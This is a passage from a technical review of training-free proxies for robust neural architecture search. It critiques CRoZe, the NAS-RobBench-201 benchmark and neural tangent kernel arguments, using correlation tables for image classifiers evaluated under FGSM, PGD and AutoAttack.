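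Retraining a random forest on new labels can adapt it to a new dataset. Without labels, only a score that depends on the images could track the change in ranking. Synflow does not use the images, and nwot barely depends on them. Jacov does depend on them, but how well it predicted APGD accuracy in the random forests of Lukasik and colleagues varied widely between datasets.

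## Comparing clean and perturbed inputs before training

Ha and colleagues designed CRoZe (consistency-based robust zero-cost proxy), which, unlike the proxies compared so far, uses perturbed images. It makes a perturbed copy of an untrained network, feeds the copy perturbed images, and measures how closely the copy matches the original network on the original images. A high score is supposed to mean that the architecture will be robust after training, both to attacks and to ordinary corruptions such as blur.

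### Does nwot reward the wrong thing?

Nwot gives an untrained network a higher score when different images produce more distinct ReLU patterns. The reasoning, which *DAS* (2022) repeats, is that a network that can distinguish inputs before training is more likely to be accurate afterwards. Ha and colleagues object that a robust network needs similar activations for an image and its perturbed copy, and conclude that the nwot criterion contradicts robustness.

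Distinguishing different images and resisting small perturbations concern different distances. Nwot compares different photographs, which typically differ by dozens of levels out of 255 at each pixel, while an attack of size 8/255 changes each pixel by at most eight levels. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) calls classes separated if any two examples from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and reports that several standard image datasets meet this condition. A classifier for such data can give different labels to images from different classes and still be constant within a distance $r$ of each image. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) describes a function that jumps halfway between two points of different classes. This function separates the points perfectly and is constant around each, although its slope at the jump is infinite.

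Random weights don't place such jumps where the classes meet, so an untrained network that separates distant images well might also react more strongly to small changes. For wide, fully connected ReLU networks, a standard formula shows how strong this link is. If two inputs form an angle $\theta$, a share $\theta/\pi$ of the next layer's units are active for one input and inactive for the other. The outputs of that layer form a new angle $\theta'$:

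$$\cos\theta' = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

Two images 60 degrees apart are about 26 degrees apart after ten layers. The share of units that respond differently to them drops from 33% in the first layer to about 15% in the eleventh. A change of 8/255 per pixel to an image with a root mean square of 0.5 rotates the image by at most 3.6 degrees, and ten layers reduce this only to 3.4 degrees. Depth therefore greatly affects what nwot measures but barely affects the response to small changes. Both angles shrink, so Ha and colleagues are right about the direction of the conflict, but the conflict is slight in these networks. The calculation assumes that the change doesn't depend on the weights, whereas an attacker uses the gradients to find a more harmful change.

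The measured correlations are mixed. After standard training on CIFAR-10, nwot predicts FGSM accuracy less well than clean accuracy (a rho of 0.522 against 0.687). Synflow shows no such drop, which is consistent with the objection that nwot favours fragile networks. But on ImageNet16-120, nwot has a rho of 0.730 with accuracy under FGSM at 4/255, the highest of the nine scores that Ha and colleagues compared, including their own. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, nwot correlates positively with robust accuracy under all seven attacks they tried. If nwot did favour fragile networks, its correlation with clean accuracy would have to be strong enough to outweigh that effect every time.

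### How CRoZe computes its score

CRoZe starts from random weights $\theta$ and one batch of images $x$ with their labels $y$. It computes the gradient of the loss for each layer $m$ and moves that layer's weights in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\theta^r_m = \theta_m + \beta\, \|\theta_m\|\, \frac{\nabla_{\theta_m} L(f_\theta(x), y)}{\|\nabla_{\theta_m} L(f_\theta(x), y)\|}$$

The step size $\beta$ sets how far each layer's weights move, as a fraction of their norm. With $\beta = 0.1$, weights with norm 5 move by 0.5. Ha and colleagues call the result the robust network, although at this point it is only a copy of the original network with a higher loss.

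The next step is an FGSM attack on this copy, which produces the perturbed images $x'$. The original network then processes $x$, and the copy processes $x'$. For each layer, CRoZe compares the outputs $z_m$ and $z^r_m$, and the weight gradients $g_m$ and $g^r_m$. It also takes one step of gradient descent on each network, $\theta_1 = \theta - \gamma g$ and $\theta^r_1 = \theta^r - \gamma g^r$, and compares the updated weights. All three comparisons use the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions:

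$$Z_m = 1 + \cos(z_m, z^r_m), \qquad P_m = 1 + \cos(\theta_{1,m}, \theta^r_{1,m}), \qquad G_m = \left|\cos(g_m, g^r_m)\right|$$

The score multiplies the three similarities within each layer and adds up the products over all $M$ layers:

$$\text{CRoZe} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} Z_m \times P_m \times G_m$$

If a layer's cosines are 0.8 for the features, 0.99 for the weights and 0.5 for the gradients, the layer contributes 1.8 × 1.99 × 0.5 = 1.79. A layer can contribute at most 2 × 2 × 1 = 4.

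Ha and colleagues reason that a network that extracts similar features from an image and its perturbed copy should give both the same label. They add the other two factors because feature similarity on a single batch may depend heavily on which images are in it. Similar weights after one step suggest that training on clean images and on perturbed ones would lead to similar networks. Aligned gradients suggest that training can improve both tasks together.

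CRoZe's network is only loosely "untrained", because the method needs an attack and one update of the weights, in addition to the labels that snip and grad-norm also need. CRoZe measures the features and gradients before the update, so the update affects only the weight similarity. It takes three gradient computations per batch, compared with one for grad-norm. In a search over 5,000 candidates, CRoZe took about 3.4 seconds per candidate and grad-norm took about 2.

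### What the score responds to

The weight similarity barely differs between architectures unless the gradient step is large. In NAS-Bench-201, a normalisation step follows every convolution and cancels any change in the overall scale of its weights. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the weights, and the cosine between the original and the perturbed weights is $1/\sqrt{1+\beta^2}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this is 0.995 for every convolution in every architecture, so only the update that follows can create differences.

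The gradient similarity has a more interesting meaning. To first order, the copy's gradient differs from the original's by two terms:

$$g^r \approx g + H\,(\theta^r - \theta) + C\,\delta$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian with respect to the weights, $\delta$ is the change to the image, and $C$ contains the mixed derivatives, which describe how the weight gradient changes with the pixels. The gradients stay aligned if both terms are small compared with $g$, so a high $G_m$ indicates that the loss is close to linear around the starting point. $G_m$ is therefore related to the Hessian eigenvalue, and as with that measure, it is uncertain whether curvature at random weights persists after training.

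The absolute value in $G_m$ is hard to justify. When the cosine is −1, a step that improves the network on clean images makes the copy worse on perturbed ones, yet this counts as much as a cosine of 1. Ha and colleagues argue that perpendicular gradients make training unpredictable. That explains why a cosine of 0 should score badly, but it doesn't explain why −1 should get the same score as 1.

A larger problem is that the score is a sum over layers, so an architecture with more layers can score higher even if each layer is no more consistent. NAS-Bench-201 repeats its cell 15 times, so as the formula is written, one more convolution in the cell adds 15 layers with weights to the network and up to 60 points to the sum. If most layers contribute similar amounts, the CRoZe score largely reflects the number of convolutions. Dividing the sum by the number of layers, $M$, would remove this dependence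 and show how much of the correlation with accuracy comes from consistency.

The perturbed images may also matter less than the design suggests. In their supplement, Ha and colleagues report that CRoZe works as well with random Gaussian noise as with the FGSM attack. They see it as a strength that the proxy doesn't depend on the type of perturbation. But to first order, random noise changes the loss far less than an attack of the same size. Unless the noise was much larger than the attack, equal results suggest that the ranking comes mainly from the weight perturbation or the number of layers.

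### How well it ranks networks

The table compares CRoZe with the parameter count and with the best of the other proxies for each kind of accuracy. All values are Spearman's rho on NAS-Bench-201. The rows for adversarial training use the same 500 networks as the earlier comparison with the parameter count.

| Training and accuracy | CRoZe | Parameter count | Best other proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, CIFAR-10, clean | 0.823 | 0.747 | 0.777 (synflow) |
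| Standard, CIFAR-10, FGSM at 8/255 | 0.826 | 0.756 | 0.778 (synflow) |
| Standard, CIFAR-100, FGSM at 4/255 | 0.693 | 0.654 | 0.789 (grad-norm) |
| Standard, ImageNet16-120, FGSM at 4/255 | 0.696 | 0.627 | 0.730 (nwot) |
| Adversarial, CIFAR-10, clean | 0.723 | 0.678 | 0.670 (operation count) |
| Adversarial, CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.501 | 0.429 | 0.420 (synflow) |
| Adversarial, CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 0.458 | 0.375 | 0.405 (grad-norm) |

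CRoZe ranks networks more accurately than the parameter count does in every row. If scores and accuracies are roughly normally distributed, CRoZe orders about 82% of pairs of networks correctly under FGSM at 8/255, compared with 78% for the parameter count. After adversarial training, CRoZe orders about 66% correctly under AutoAttack and the parameter count 63%. Both scores rank the same 500 networks, so much of the sampling error cancels when comparing them, and CRoZe's small lead is probably real.

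On CIFAR-10, CRoZe predicts clean accuracy about as well as FGSM accuracy after standard training, and considerably better than PGD or AutoAttack accuracy after adversarial training. Ideally, a proxy designed to measure consistency under perturbation would predict robust accuracy better than clean accuracy. Part of CRoZe's correlation with robust accuracy must come from its correlation with clean accuracy, though the published correlations aren't enough to calculate how much.

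For networks with standard training, the main paper gives rank correlations under only one attack, FGSM, the weakest of the usual ones. In the supplement, CRoZe's rank correlation (rho) with accuracy under PGD at 1/255 is 0.188, while a combination of snip and nwot reaches 0.543. This means that CRoZe puts about 56% of pairs of networks in the right order, and the combination about 69%. The corruption results in the same table contradict another table in the supplement, so the comparison needs an independent check. If it is right, snip and nwot together predict robustness to PGD far better than CRoZe does, even though nwot's criterion supposedly contradicts robustness.

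The attack size used for the PGD result after adversarial training is also uncertain, because the supplement lists it as 1 rather than 8. In a separate test, Ha and colleagues report that adversarially trained networks drop from 84% accuracy on clean inputs to 41% under PGD. Such a large drop is implausible at 1/255, so 8/255 is the more likely size if both tests used the same attack.

Ha and colleagues also claim that CRoZe predicts robustness to corruptions. On CIFAR-10, its rho is 0.743 for weather effects and 0.565 for digital distortions, but only 0.236 for blur and 0.190 for noise. Grad-norm and grasp do better on noise.

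### The highest and lowest scores

Ha and colleagues also drew 300 architectures from NAS-Bench-201 and compared the five with the highest CRoZe scores to the five with the lowest, leaving out networks with robust accuracy below 20%. The first three columns of numbers give each group's average accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent. The last column divides PGD accuracy by clean accuracy.

| Networks | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Share kept under PGD |
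|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five | Standard | 89.62 | 61.08 | 26.09 | 29% |
| Bottom five | Standard | 61.34 | 17.01 | 19.35 | 32% |
| Top five | Adversarial | 84.36 | 66.48 | 40.55 | 48% |
| Bottom five | Adversarial | 51.64 | 37.20 | 22.59 | 44% |

The top five have higher accuracy throughout, which Ha and colleagues call strong evidence for the proxy. But the bottom five are poor classifiers even without an attack. After standard training, they keep a slightly larger share of their clean accuracy under PGD than the top five do. After adversarial training, the top five lead by 18 points under PGD, but most of that gap reflects their higher clean accuracy. The lead would still have been almost 16 points if the bottom five had kept 48% of their clean accuracy, as the top five did.

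The exception is FGSM after standard training, where the top five keep 68% of their clean accuracy and the bottom five keep only 28%. The two attacks probably used different perturbation sizes, because the bottom five do worse under FGSM than under PGD, which is normally the stronger attack.

Ha and colleagues used the CRoZe score to select one architecture from the same kind of pool, then compared its features across 18 versions of the input: clean images, images attacked with FGSM and PGD, and 15 corruptions. Its features varied less than those of the networks that had performed best under FGSM or PGD. Among the adversarially trained networks, the features of the one most robust to PGD varied 2.48 times as much as those of the CRoZe-selected network. Ha and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the PGD-robust network had overfitted to one kind of perturbation. The result also counts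 against their premise, because the network most robust to PGD did not have the most consistent features.

### Searching the DARTS space

A designer would use CRoZe to choose which architectures to train. On NAS-Bench-201, Ha and colleagues started a search from high-scoring architectures and sampled near the best of them. They found relatively robust networks after fewer than 50 samples. The benchmark already contained each sample's accuracy, so they could check candidates during the search.

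The CRoZe search scored 5,000 candidates from the DARTS search space and selected the best for training. It was repeated three times. The results were compared with those of four conventional methods, which train one large network containing all the candidates. PC-DARTS and DrNAS search for clean accuracy, while RobNet and AdvRush also search for robustness. After standard training on CIFAR-10, the CRoZe networks averaged 20.51% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 14.94% for AdvRush, and the CRoZe search was 14.7 times as fast. PC-DARTS came second under FGSM with 17.74%, with a standard deviation of 3.44 points between searches. It had slightly better clean accuracy than CRoZe (95.14% against 94.34%), and its search took half as long.

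The comparison after adversarial training is more relevant to robustness. Ha and colleagues report that CRoZe has the best average over five attacks. Two, PGD and AutoAttack, are standard tests of robustness. CW usually searches for the smallest successful change instead of staying within a fixed limit, SPSA estimates gradients from the network's outputs, and LGV transfers attacks made on other networks. The last column below averages the four attacks other than CW. Accuracies are in percent, and the reported search times are for CIFAR-10.

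| Method | Search time (seconds) | PGD | AutoAttack | CW | Average of five | Average without CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC-DARTS | 8,355 | 52.16 | 48.82 | 9.85 | 55.23 | 66.58 |
| DrNAS | 46,857 | 54.66 | 52.40 | 6.44 | 55.80 | 68.14 |
| RobNet | 274,062 | 50.62 | 46.34 | 22.91 | 55.70 | 63.90 |
| AdvRush | 251,245 | 53.89 | 51.88 | 6.68 | 55.37 | 67.55 |
| grad-norm | 9,740 | 49.86 | 46.69 | 12.02 | 51.61 | 61.75 |
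| synflow | 10,138 | 45.95 | 42.45 | 26.50 | 52.96 | 59.58 |
| CRoZe | 17,066 | 52.17 | 48.14 | 19.13 | 55.94 | 65.15 |

CRoZe's lead depends on the CW column. Without it, CRoZe drops from first place to fourth, 3 points behind DrNAS. Under AutoAttack, CRoZe trails DrNAS by more than 4 points.

There are good reasons to distrust the CW results. The DrNAS network scores 52.40% under AutoAttack but only 6.44% under CW. If both attacks had the same limit on perturbation size, CW would have had to succeed where all four attacks in AutoAttack failed on about 46% of the test images. CW almost certainly made larger changes to the images, but Ha and colleagues don't state how large. The CW results also reverse much of the ranking, with synflow's network first under CW and last under both PGD and AutoAttack.

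SPSA is uninformative for the opposite reason, because the SPSA column mostly repeats clean accuracy. The PC-DARTS network scores 86.00% under SPSA and 86.02% on clean images. The RobNet network scores slightly higher under SPSA than without any attack, which cannot happen when both figures describe the same images.

CRoZe still finds a better network than the other proxies do. Under AutoAttack, its network scores 1.5 points higher than grad-norm's and 5.7 points higher than synflow's. But PC-DARTS, which does not take robustness into account and needs half the time, finds a network that matches CRoZe's under PGD and does slightly better under AutoAttack. CRoZe is faster than only the slower conventional methods.

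### Removing one similarity at a time

Ha and colleagues tested whether CRoZe needs all three of its factors. On NAS-Bench-201, every combination of two or three factors selected the same architecture. Feature similarity alone selected a slightly worse one, with 93.30% clean accuracy instead of 93.70%. The sum over layers may favour cells with many convolutions, which would explain why feature similarity alone selected an accurate network rather than one that ignores its input and so has perfectly consistent features.

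The combinations selected different architectures on the DARTS search space. After standard training on CIFAR-10, they had the following accuracies in percent:

| Factors in the score | Clean | Corruptions | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 94.37 | 72.26 | 16.87 |
| Features and weights | 94.99 | 74.06 | 16.82 |
| Features and gradients | 94.30 | 74.91 | 16.67 |
| Weights and gradients | 94.34 | 74.46 | 15.71 |
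| All three | 94.45 | 74.63 | 22.38 |

The full score improves accuracy by about 5.5 points under FGSM and by almost nothing elsewhere. Ha and colleagues conclude that all three factors are necessary. Oddly, adding either weights or gradients to features slightly lowers FGSM accuracy, while adding both raises it sharply. This could reflect a real interaction between the factors or chance variation in the search. The ablation doesn't report how much results vary across repeated searches, and in the main comparison FGSM accuracy varied by 1 to 3 points between searches with the same method.

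Ha and colleagues also emphasise feature similarity, because the score without it selected the network with the lowest average performance. That network averaged 52.86, against 53.03 for the one selected by feature similarity alone, and the average counts FGSM accuracy twice, once directly and once through its harmonic mean with clean accuracy. In their supplement, however, leaving out feature similarity slightly raises the rank correlation (rho). Feature similarity is the part of CRoZe that follows from the objection to nwot, so these results are weak support for the idea that consistent features before training lead to robustness afterwards.

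### Stability between early and trained scores

A proxy measured before training is useful only if the differences it detects persist after training, which was seriously in doubt for the Jacobian norm. Ha and colleagues checked this for CRoZe by recomputing it on 300 NAS-Bench-201 networks after ten training steps and again after full training. The scores from before training correlated closely with those after ten steps (rho = 0.995) and after full training (rho = 0.970). For the individual factors in CRoZe, the correlation between initial and fully trained values was 0.979 for gradients, 0.940 for features and 0.537 for weights.

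Ha and colleagues say that these results validate the proxy's ability to represent the fully trained model. The results show that CRoZe would rank the architectures in nearly the same order after training, but not that this order reflects robustness. The number of convolutions in a network is the same before and after training, so its correlation in this test would be 1. If CRoZe mostly depends on the number of layers, we would expect its ranking to change little with training.

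The published correlations even limit how closely the trained score could track robustness. Suppose the stability of 0.970 also holds for the 500 adversarially trained networks, where the early score has a rho of 0.458 with AutoAttack accuracy. Three rankings can't have arbitrary correlations with one another, so the rho between the trained score and AutoAttack accuracy must lie in the range

$$0.970 \times 0.458 \pm \sqrt{(1 - 0.970^2)(1 - 0.458^2)} = 0.44 \pm 0.22$$

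Even after full training, then, CRoZe's correlation with AutoAttack accuracy could be at most about 0.66.

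## When the networks are trained to resist attacks

Standard training leaves networks almost defenceless against strong attacks, so a designer who needs robustness will normally use adversarial training and want the architecture that does best under it. Ha and colleagues adversarially trained 500 networks, which is a small sample for judging how well proxies identify that architecture. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained the whole search space in *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training*.

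Wu and colleagues built their benchmark, NAS-RobBench-201, by training all 6,466 distinct architectures of NAS-Bench-201 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120. They used three random seeds per dataset, for a total of about 58,000 networks. Each network trained for 50 epochs on images attacked with seven-step PGD at 8/255. Training all the architectures with one seed on one dataset occupied 350 GPUs for about 34 hours, and the whole benchmark took about 107,000 GPU hours. The researchers then measured each network's accuracy on clean images, under FGSM and 20-step PGD at 3/255 and 8/255, and under AutoAttack at 8/255.

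After adversarial training, strong attacks no longer reduce all architectures to similar accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the most robust architecture has 69.2% accuracy under PGD with perturbations of 3/255 and 48.2% with perturbations of 8/255.

### Robust accuracy follows clean accuracy

On CIFAR-10, the Spearman correlation between architectures' clean accuracy and their PGD accuracy at 8/255 is 0.985 after adversarial training and 0.322 after standard training. If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the architecture with higher clean accuracy also has higher PGD accuracy in about 95% of pairs after adversarial training, but in only about 61% after standard training.

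PGD accuracy after standard training is also a poor guide to PGD accuracy after adversarial training, with a rho of 0.382. Wu and colleagues conclude that the data of Jung and colleagues may not identify the architectures that are robust after adversarial training. But other measurements from standard training do much better:

| Measured after standard training | Rho with clean accuracy after adversarial training | Rho with PGD accuracy after adversarial training |
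|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.977 | 0.970 |
| FGSM accuracy at 8/255 | 0.898 | 0.937 |
| PGD accuracy at 8/255 | 0.313 | 0.382 |

Ranking the architectures by clean accuracy after standard training, which NAS-Bench-201 already provided, gives almost the same order as ranking them by PGD accuracy after adversarial training. So mostly the same architectures do well under both kinds of training. The value of 0.382 is probably low because PGD at 8/255 leaves undefended networks with too little accuracy to rank.

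Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, evolve architectures for robustness under standard training. They score the candidates with FGSM because they expect nearly all of them to score close to zero under stronger attacks. They also penalise any network that gives more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images the same label, since such a network can look robust without having learned to classify the images.

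In NAS-RobBench-201, therefore, a proxy that predicts clean accuracy predicts robustness almost as well. If a proxy has a rho of 0.80 with clean accuracy and contains no other information about robustness, its rho with PGD accuracy will still be about 0.985 × 0.80 = 0.79. Someone who saw only the 0.79 might mistake it for strong evidence that the proxy measures resistance to attacks.

Other results from the benchmark also suggest that a single ranking fits most of these architectures. PGD accuracy at 8/255 correlates with accuracy under 14 of 15 ordinary corruptions at their highest severity (rho above 0.9), but for reduced contrast rho is −0.57. The rankings by robust accuracy are similar on all three datasets, whereas Jung and colleagues found almost no agreement between datasets under multi-step attacks after standard training. Similar rankings across datasets help scores that ignore the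 data, such as the parameter count, because the one ranking they produce can be right for every dataset.

Wu and colleagues found that the clean and robust rankings match well among the weaker architectures but less well among the best ones, which are the ones a designer would choose from.

### Removing the effect of clean accuracy

The partial correlation between a proxy $s$ and robust accuracy $r$ can control for clean accuracy $c$ instead of the parameter count, to show whether the proxy contains information about robustness beyond what clean accuracy provides. With $\rho_{rc} = 0.985$ and $\rho_{sc} = 0.80$, the denominator of the partial correlation is only 0.10, so proxies with similar raw correlations can have very different partial correlations. A proxy with a rho of 0.82 on PGD accuracy would have a partial correlation of 0.31. With a rho of 0.76, its partial correlation would be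 −0.27, and it would tend to rank less robust architectures higher among those with equal clean accuracy.

Wu and colleagues don't report partial correlations, but their published figures are enough to calculate them for the three measurements in the table above. These correlate each measurement, taken after standard training, with PGD accuracy after adversarial training, controlling for clean accuracy after adversarial training. The partial correlation is 0.69 for FGSM accuracy, 0.45 for PGD accuracy and about 0.2 for clean accuracy.

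Each of these measurements requires a trained network, so they aren't proxies, but they show that clean accuracy doesn't fully predict robustness. Clean accuracy accounts for 97% of the variance in the PGD ranking (0.985 squared), and how well a network withstands a single gradient step after standard training is quite informative about the remaining 3%. To count as a robustness proxy, a measurement would have to predict part of that 3% from random weights.

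### A check on the 500 networks

The near-perfect agreement between clean and robust accuracy conflicts with the results of Ha and colleagues. Among their 500 networks, CRoZe has a rho of 0.723 with clean accuracy and 0.501 with PGD accuracy. If clean and PGD accuracy had a rho of 0.985 with each other, CRoZe's correlation with PGD accuracy could not be so low, because a partial correlation cannot fall below −1:

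$$\rho_{sr} \;\ge\; \rho_{sc}\,\rho_{rc} - \sqrt{(1 - \rho_{sc}^2)(1 - \rho_{rc}^2)} = 0.712 - 0.119 = 0.593$$

The table shows the same calculation for the other scores except plain, whose correlations are near zero. The last column is the reported PGD correlation divided by the clean correlation.

| Score | Clean | PGD, lowest possible at 0.985 | PGD, reported | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRoZe | 0.723 | 0.593 | 0.501 | 0.69 |
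| Parameter count | 0.678 | 0.541 | 0.429 | 0.63 |
| Operation count | 0.670 | 0.532 | 0.418 | 0.62 |
| grad-norm | 0.659 | 0.519 | 0.400 | 0.61 |
| synflow | 0.635 | 0.492 | 0.420 | 0.66 |
| nwot | 0.600 | 0.453 | 0.381 | 0.64 |
| fisher | 0.482 | 0.324 | 0.276 | 0.57 |
| grasp | 0.470 | 0.311 | 0.341 | 0.73 |

Every score in the table except grasp falls below its minimum, so clean and PGD accuracy must have agreed less closely in these 500 networks than in NAS-RobBench-201. The grad-norm row alone shows that the rho between the two accuracies was at most 0.953.

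A sample with too few weak architectures could give a lower value, since the two rankings agree best among weak architectures. Random variation between training runs would also lower it, if Ha and colleagues trained each network only once. Chance in the sampling is not a plausible cause, because if the true value were 0.985, random samples of 500 would nearly always give a value between 0.98 and 0.99.

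A difference in training seems more likely. In a related test by Ha and colleagues, the five networks with the highest CRoZe scores averaged 84.4% clean accuracy and 40.6% accuracy under PGD. The most robust architecture in NAS-RobBench-201 has 79.4% clean accuracy and 48.2% under PGD. Although both studies trained against seven-step PGD at 8/255, the networks of Ha and colleagues had higher clean accuracy and much lower robust accuracy.

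Longer training could produce this pattern through robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks and then declines as training continues. If some architectures overfit more than others, their rankings by clean and robust accuracy will diverge. The value of 0.985 would then apply only to one training recipe, not to adversarial training in general. However, clean and robust accuracy also agree outside NAS-Bench-201, with a rho of 0.86 between clean and PGD accuracy among the seven adversarially trained networks from the DARTS search space that Ha and colleagues compared.

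If a score predicts PGD accuracy only through clean accuracy, its partial correlation is zero and its ratio in the last column equals the correlation between the two accuracies. The ratios run from 0.57 to 0.73, a narrow range given that each correlation has a standard error of about 0.04. A simple explanation that fits all eight scores fairly well is that the two accuracies had a rho of about 0.65 and no score, including CRoZe, added much information about robustness. The published figures can't confirm this, since every score in the table would have a positive partial correlation if the real rho was 0.5 and a negative one if it was 0.9. Publishing the correlation between clean and PGD accuracy for these 500 networks would resolve the question.

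### What a fixed kernel would predict

The neural tangent kernel offers a theoretical reason why an untrained network might contain information about the trained one. In an extremely wide network, the weights barely move during training and the kernel stays almost constant, which theorists call the lazy regime. A constant kernel, together with the labels and the initial outputs, determines the course of training, so a proxy computed from the untrained kernel would have a sound basis in this regime.

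Wu and colleagues extend this reasoning to training that mixes clean and attacked images. Their theorem involves three kernels. The clean kernel compares unaltered images, the robust kernel compares attacked images, and the twice-perturbed kernel compares images that the attacker has altered and then altered again from the new position. All the attacks use the untrained network. Which kernel matters depends on the training and on the kind of accuracy:

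| Training | Kernel for clean accuracy | Kernel for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Clean | Robust |
| Adversarial | Robust | Twice-perturbed |

The images in the kernel are perturbed once for an attack during training and once for an attack at test time. Mixed training combines the kernels, with additional terms that compare images at neighbouring levels of perturbation. For a network with $L$ layers and $N$ training examples labelled −1 or 1, the theorem says that the expected error is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

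$$\sqrt{\frac{L^2\, y^\top K^{-1} y}{N}}$$

plus a term that shrinks as $N$ grows.

The bound gets worse as $y^\top K^{-1} y$ grows, which happens when images of different classes are similar under the kernel. Suppose two images have different labels, and the kernel is 1 between each image and itself and $c$ between the two. Then $y^\top K^{-1} y$ equals $2/(1 - c)$, which is 4 for $c = 0.5$ and 20 for $c = 0.9$. An attack that makes such images more alike raises $c$, so the bound is better for architectures whose kernels still separate the classes after two rounds of attack.

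If the two images have the same label, the expression is $2/(1 + c)$, so similarity helps. Kernel-based searches usually replace the whole expression with a simpler bound, the squared length of $y$ divided by the kernel's smallest eigenvalue. In the example, this bound is $2/(1 - c)$ whatever the labels are. For two images of the same class with $c = 0.9$, the bound is 20, while the true value is 1.05. So a score based on the smallest eigenvalue penalises a network for treating images of the same class alike, even though that should make them easier to classify.

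The theorem covers sufficiently wide networks that classify data into two classes and are trained in a single pass over the data. The architectures may differ in activation function, skip connections and filter size, but the theorem doesn't cover the average pooling in many NAS-Bench-201 cells. It gives an upper limit on the error, and an architecture with a smaller limit doesn't necessarily have a smaller error.

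*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Ullah and colleagues, 2022) proves that wide networks trained in the lazy regime can generalise well and still be vulnerable to an attack of a single gradient step. This doesn't contradict the result of Wu and colleagues, because their upper limit on the robust error may exceed 100%, in which case it guarantees nothing. The theory linking the initial kernel to the final network is therefore most reliable for networks that are easy to fool.

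### Kernels that change during training

The kernels of real networks change during training. In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and recomputed the kernel on 500 training images as training went on. They measured the distance between two kernels as one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The kernel changed rapidly in the first epochs and was close to its final form after about 30 of the 100 epochs.

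Adversarial training produced a different kernel than standard training did. When Loo and colleagues switched a network from standard to adversarial training halfway through, its kernel changed again, but much less than it had at the start.

They also tested directly what each kernel is worth. They froze the kernel at a chosen point by replacing the network with a linear approximation around its current weights $\theta_t$, and removed everything the network had learned up to then apart from the kernel:

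$$f(x) = (\theta - \theta_t) \cdot \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_t}(x)$$

They then trained this linear model on either clean or attacked images. The table shows the resulting CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent, with PGD at 4/255.

| Frozen kernel | Clean images: clean accuracy | Clean images: PGD | Attacked images: clean accuracy | Attacked images: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At initialisation | 34.11 | 0.00 | 10.46 | 6.27 |
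| After standard training | 85.06 | 41.41 | 84.85 | 76.15 |
| After adversarial training | 79.65 | 55.46 | 81.23 | 57.50 |

Ordinary adversarial training, with nothing frozen, reached 81.58% clean accuracy and 51.77% under PGD. Adversarial training with the initial kernel did no better than guessing, so the initial kernel doesn't explain the robustness of an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

The 76.15% in the middle row is far above what ordinary adversarial training achieved, but it may be too high. Loo and colleagues point out that PGD is unproven against linear models of this kind, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. This doubt doesn't change the conclusion about the initial kernel, because a stronger attack could only lower its already negligible scores.

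Attacks computed from the initial kernel also failed to fool the fully trained networks. Loo and colleagues therefore doubt that theories of adversarial examples at initialisation, including Bartlett and colleagues' work on random ReLU networks, describe practical networks.

Other studies differ on how long the kernel keeps changing. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) reports that adversarial training reaches the lazy regime, where the kernel nearly stops changing, much earlier than standard training. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) says that earlier work looked only at the early stage of training, and finds that the kernel can keep changing after it. In either case, the network soon has a different kernel from the one a proxy measures before training. A score computed after a few epochs would have a better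 theoretical basis, but it would require some training.

A kernel proxy could still be useful, because it only has to rank architectures, and those with better initial kernels might also have better kernels after training. Loo and colleagues studied only one architecture, so their results can't show whether this happens. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an analysis in the lazy regime can't fully explain practical networks. They cite a search method by Mok and colleagues (2022) that adds measurements to account for what the network learns.

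### Kernel scores and measured accuracy

Wu and colleagues compared scores from clean, robust and twice-perturbed kernels with the accuracies in their benchmark. The robust kernels correlated notably better with accuracy after adversarial training than the clean kernel did, which is consistent with the theorem. The correlations also rose with the size of the attack used to measure accuracy.

That rise is the best sign so far that a score can carry information beyond clean accuracy. If a score has a positive correlation with clean accuracy and a higher one with PGD accuracy, its partial correlation with PGD accuracy, controlling for clean accuracy, must be positive. By contrast, the main proxies in Ha and colleagues' data have lower correlations with PGD accuracy than with clean accuracy.

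However, the scores don't measure what the theorem is about. Wu and colleagues estimate the kernel's smallest eigenvalue by its Frobenius norm, which depends mainly on the largest eigenvalues. For example, a kernel with eigenvalues 10 and 0.1 has a norm of 10.0005. Doubling the smaller eigenvalue to 0.2 would halve the simpler bound on $y^\top K^{-1} y$ but raise the norm only to 10.002.

Kernels built with FGSM attacks also tended to correlate better with accuracy than kernels built with PGD. The theorem assumes the worst possible attack, which PGD approximates more closely than FGSM does. If the correlations came from the mechanism in the theorem, the PGD kernels should have correlated better.

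Network size could explain part of the result. The diagonal entries of the kernel are squared gradient lengths summed over all the weights, so the norm may grow with the number of convolutions. Wu and colleagues compare the kernel scores only with one another, not with the parameter count. After standard training, the parameter count also correlates slightly better with FGSM accuracy than with clean accuracy (0.756 against 0.747), so a score can show this pattern without using a kernel.

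### How much a search can gain

Wu and colleagues also ran several search methods on the benchmark. Local search and random search could look up the accuracy of 150 trained architectures per run, and the figures for these two methods are averages over 100 runs. KNAS, EigenNAS, NASI and nwot are training-free, and the first three use the kernel. KNAS computed its kernel on images attacked with PGD. DARTS, like AdvRush, trains one large network. The accuracies are for CIFAR-10, in percent.

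| Method | Clean | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Most robust architecture | 79.4 | 48.2 |
| Local search on PGD accuracy | 79.4 | 48.1 |
| Local search on clean accuracy | 79.6 | 47.8 |
| Random search on PGD accuracy | 77.1 | 47.1 |
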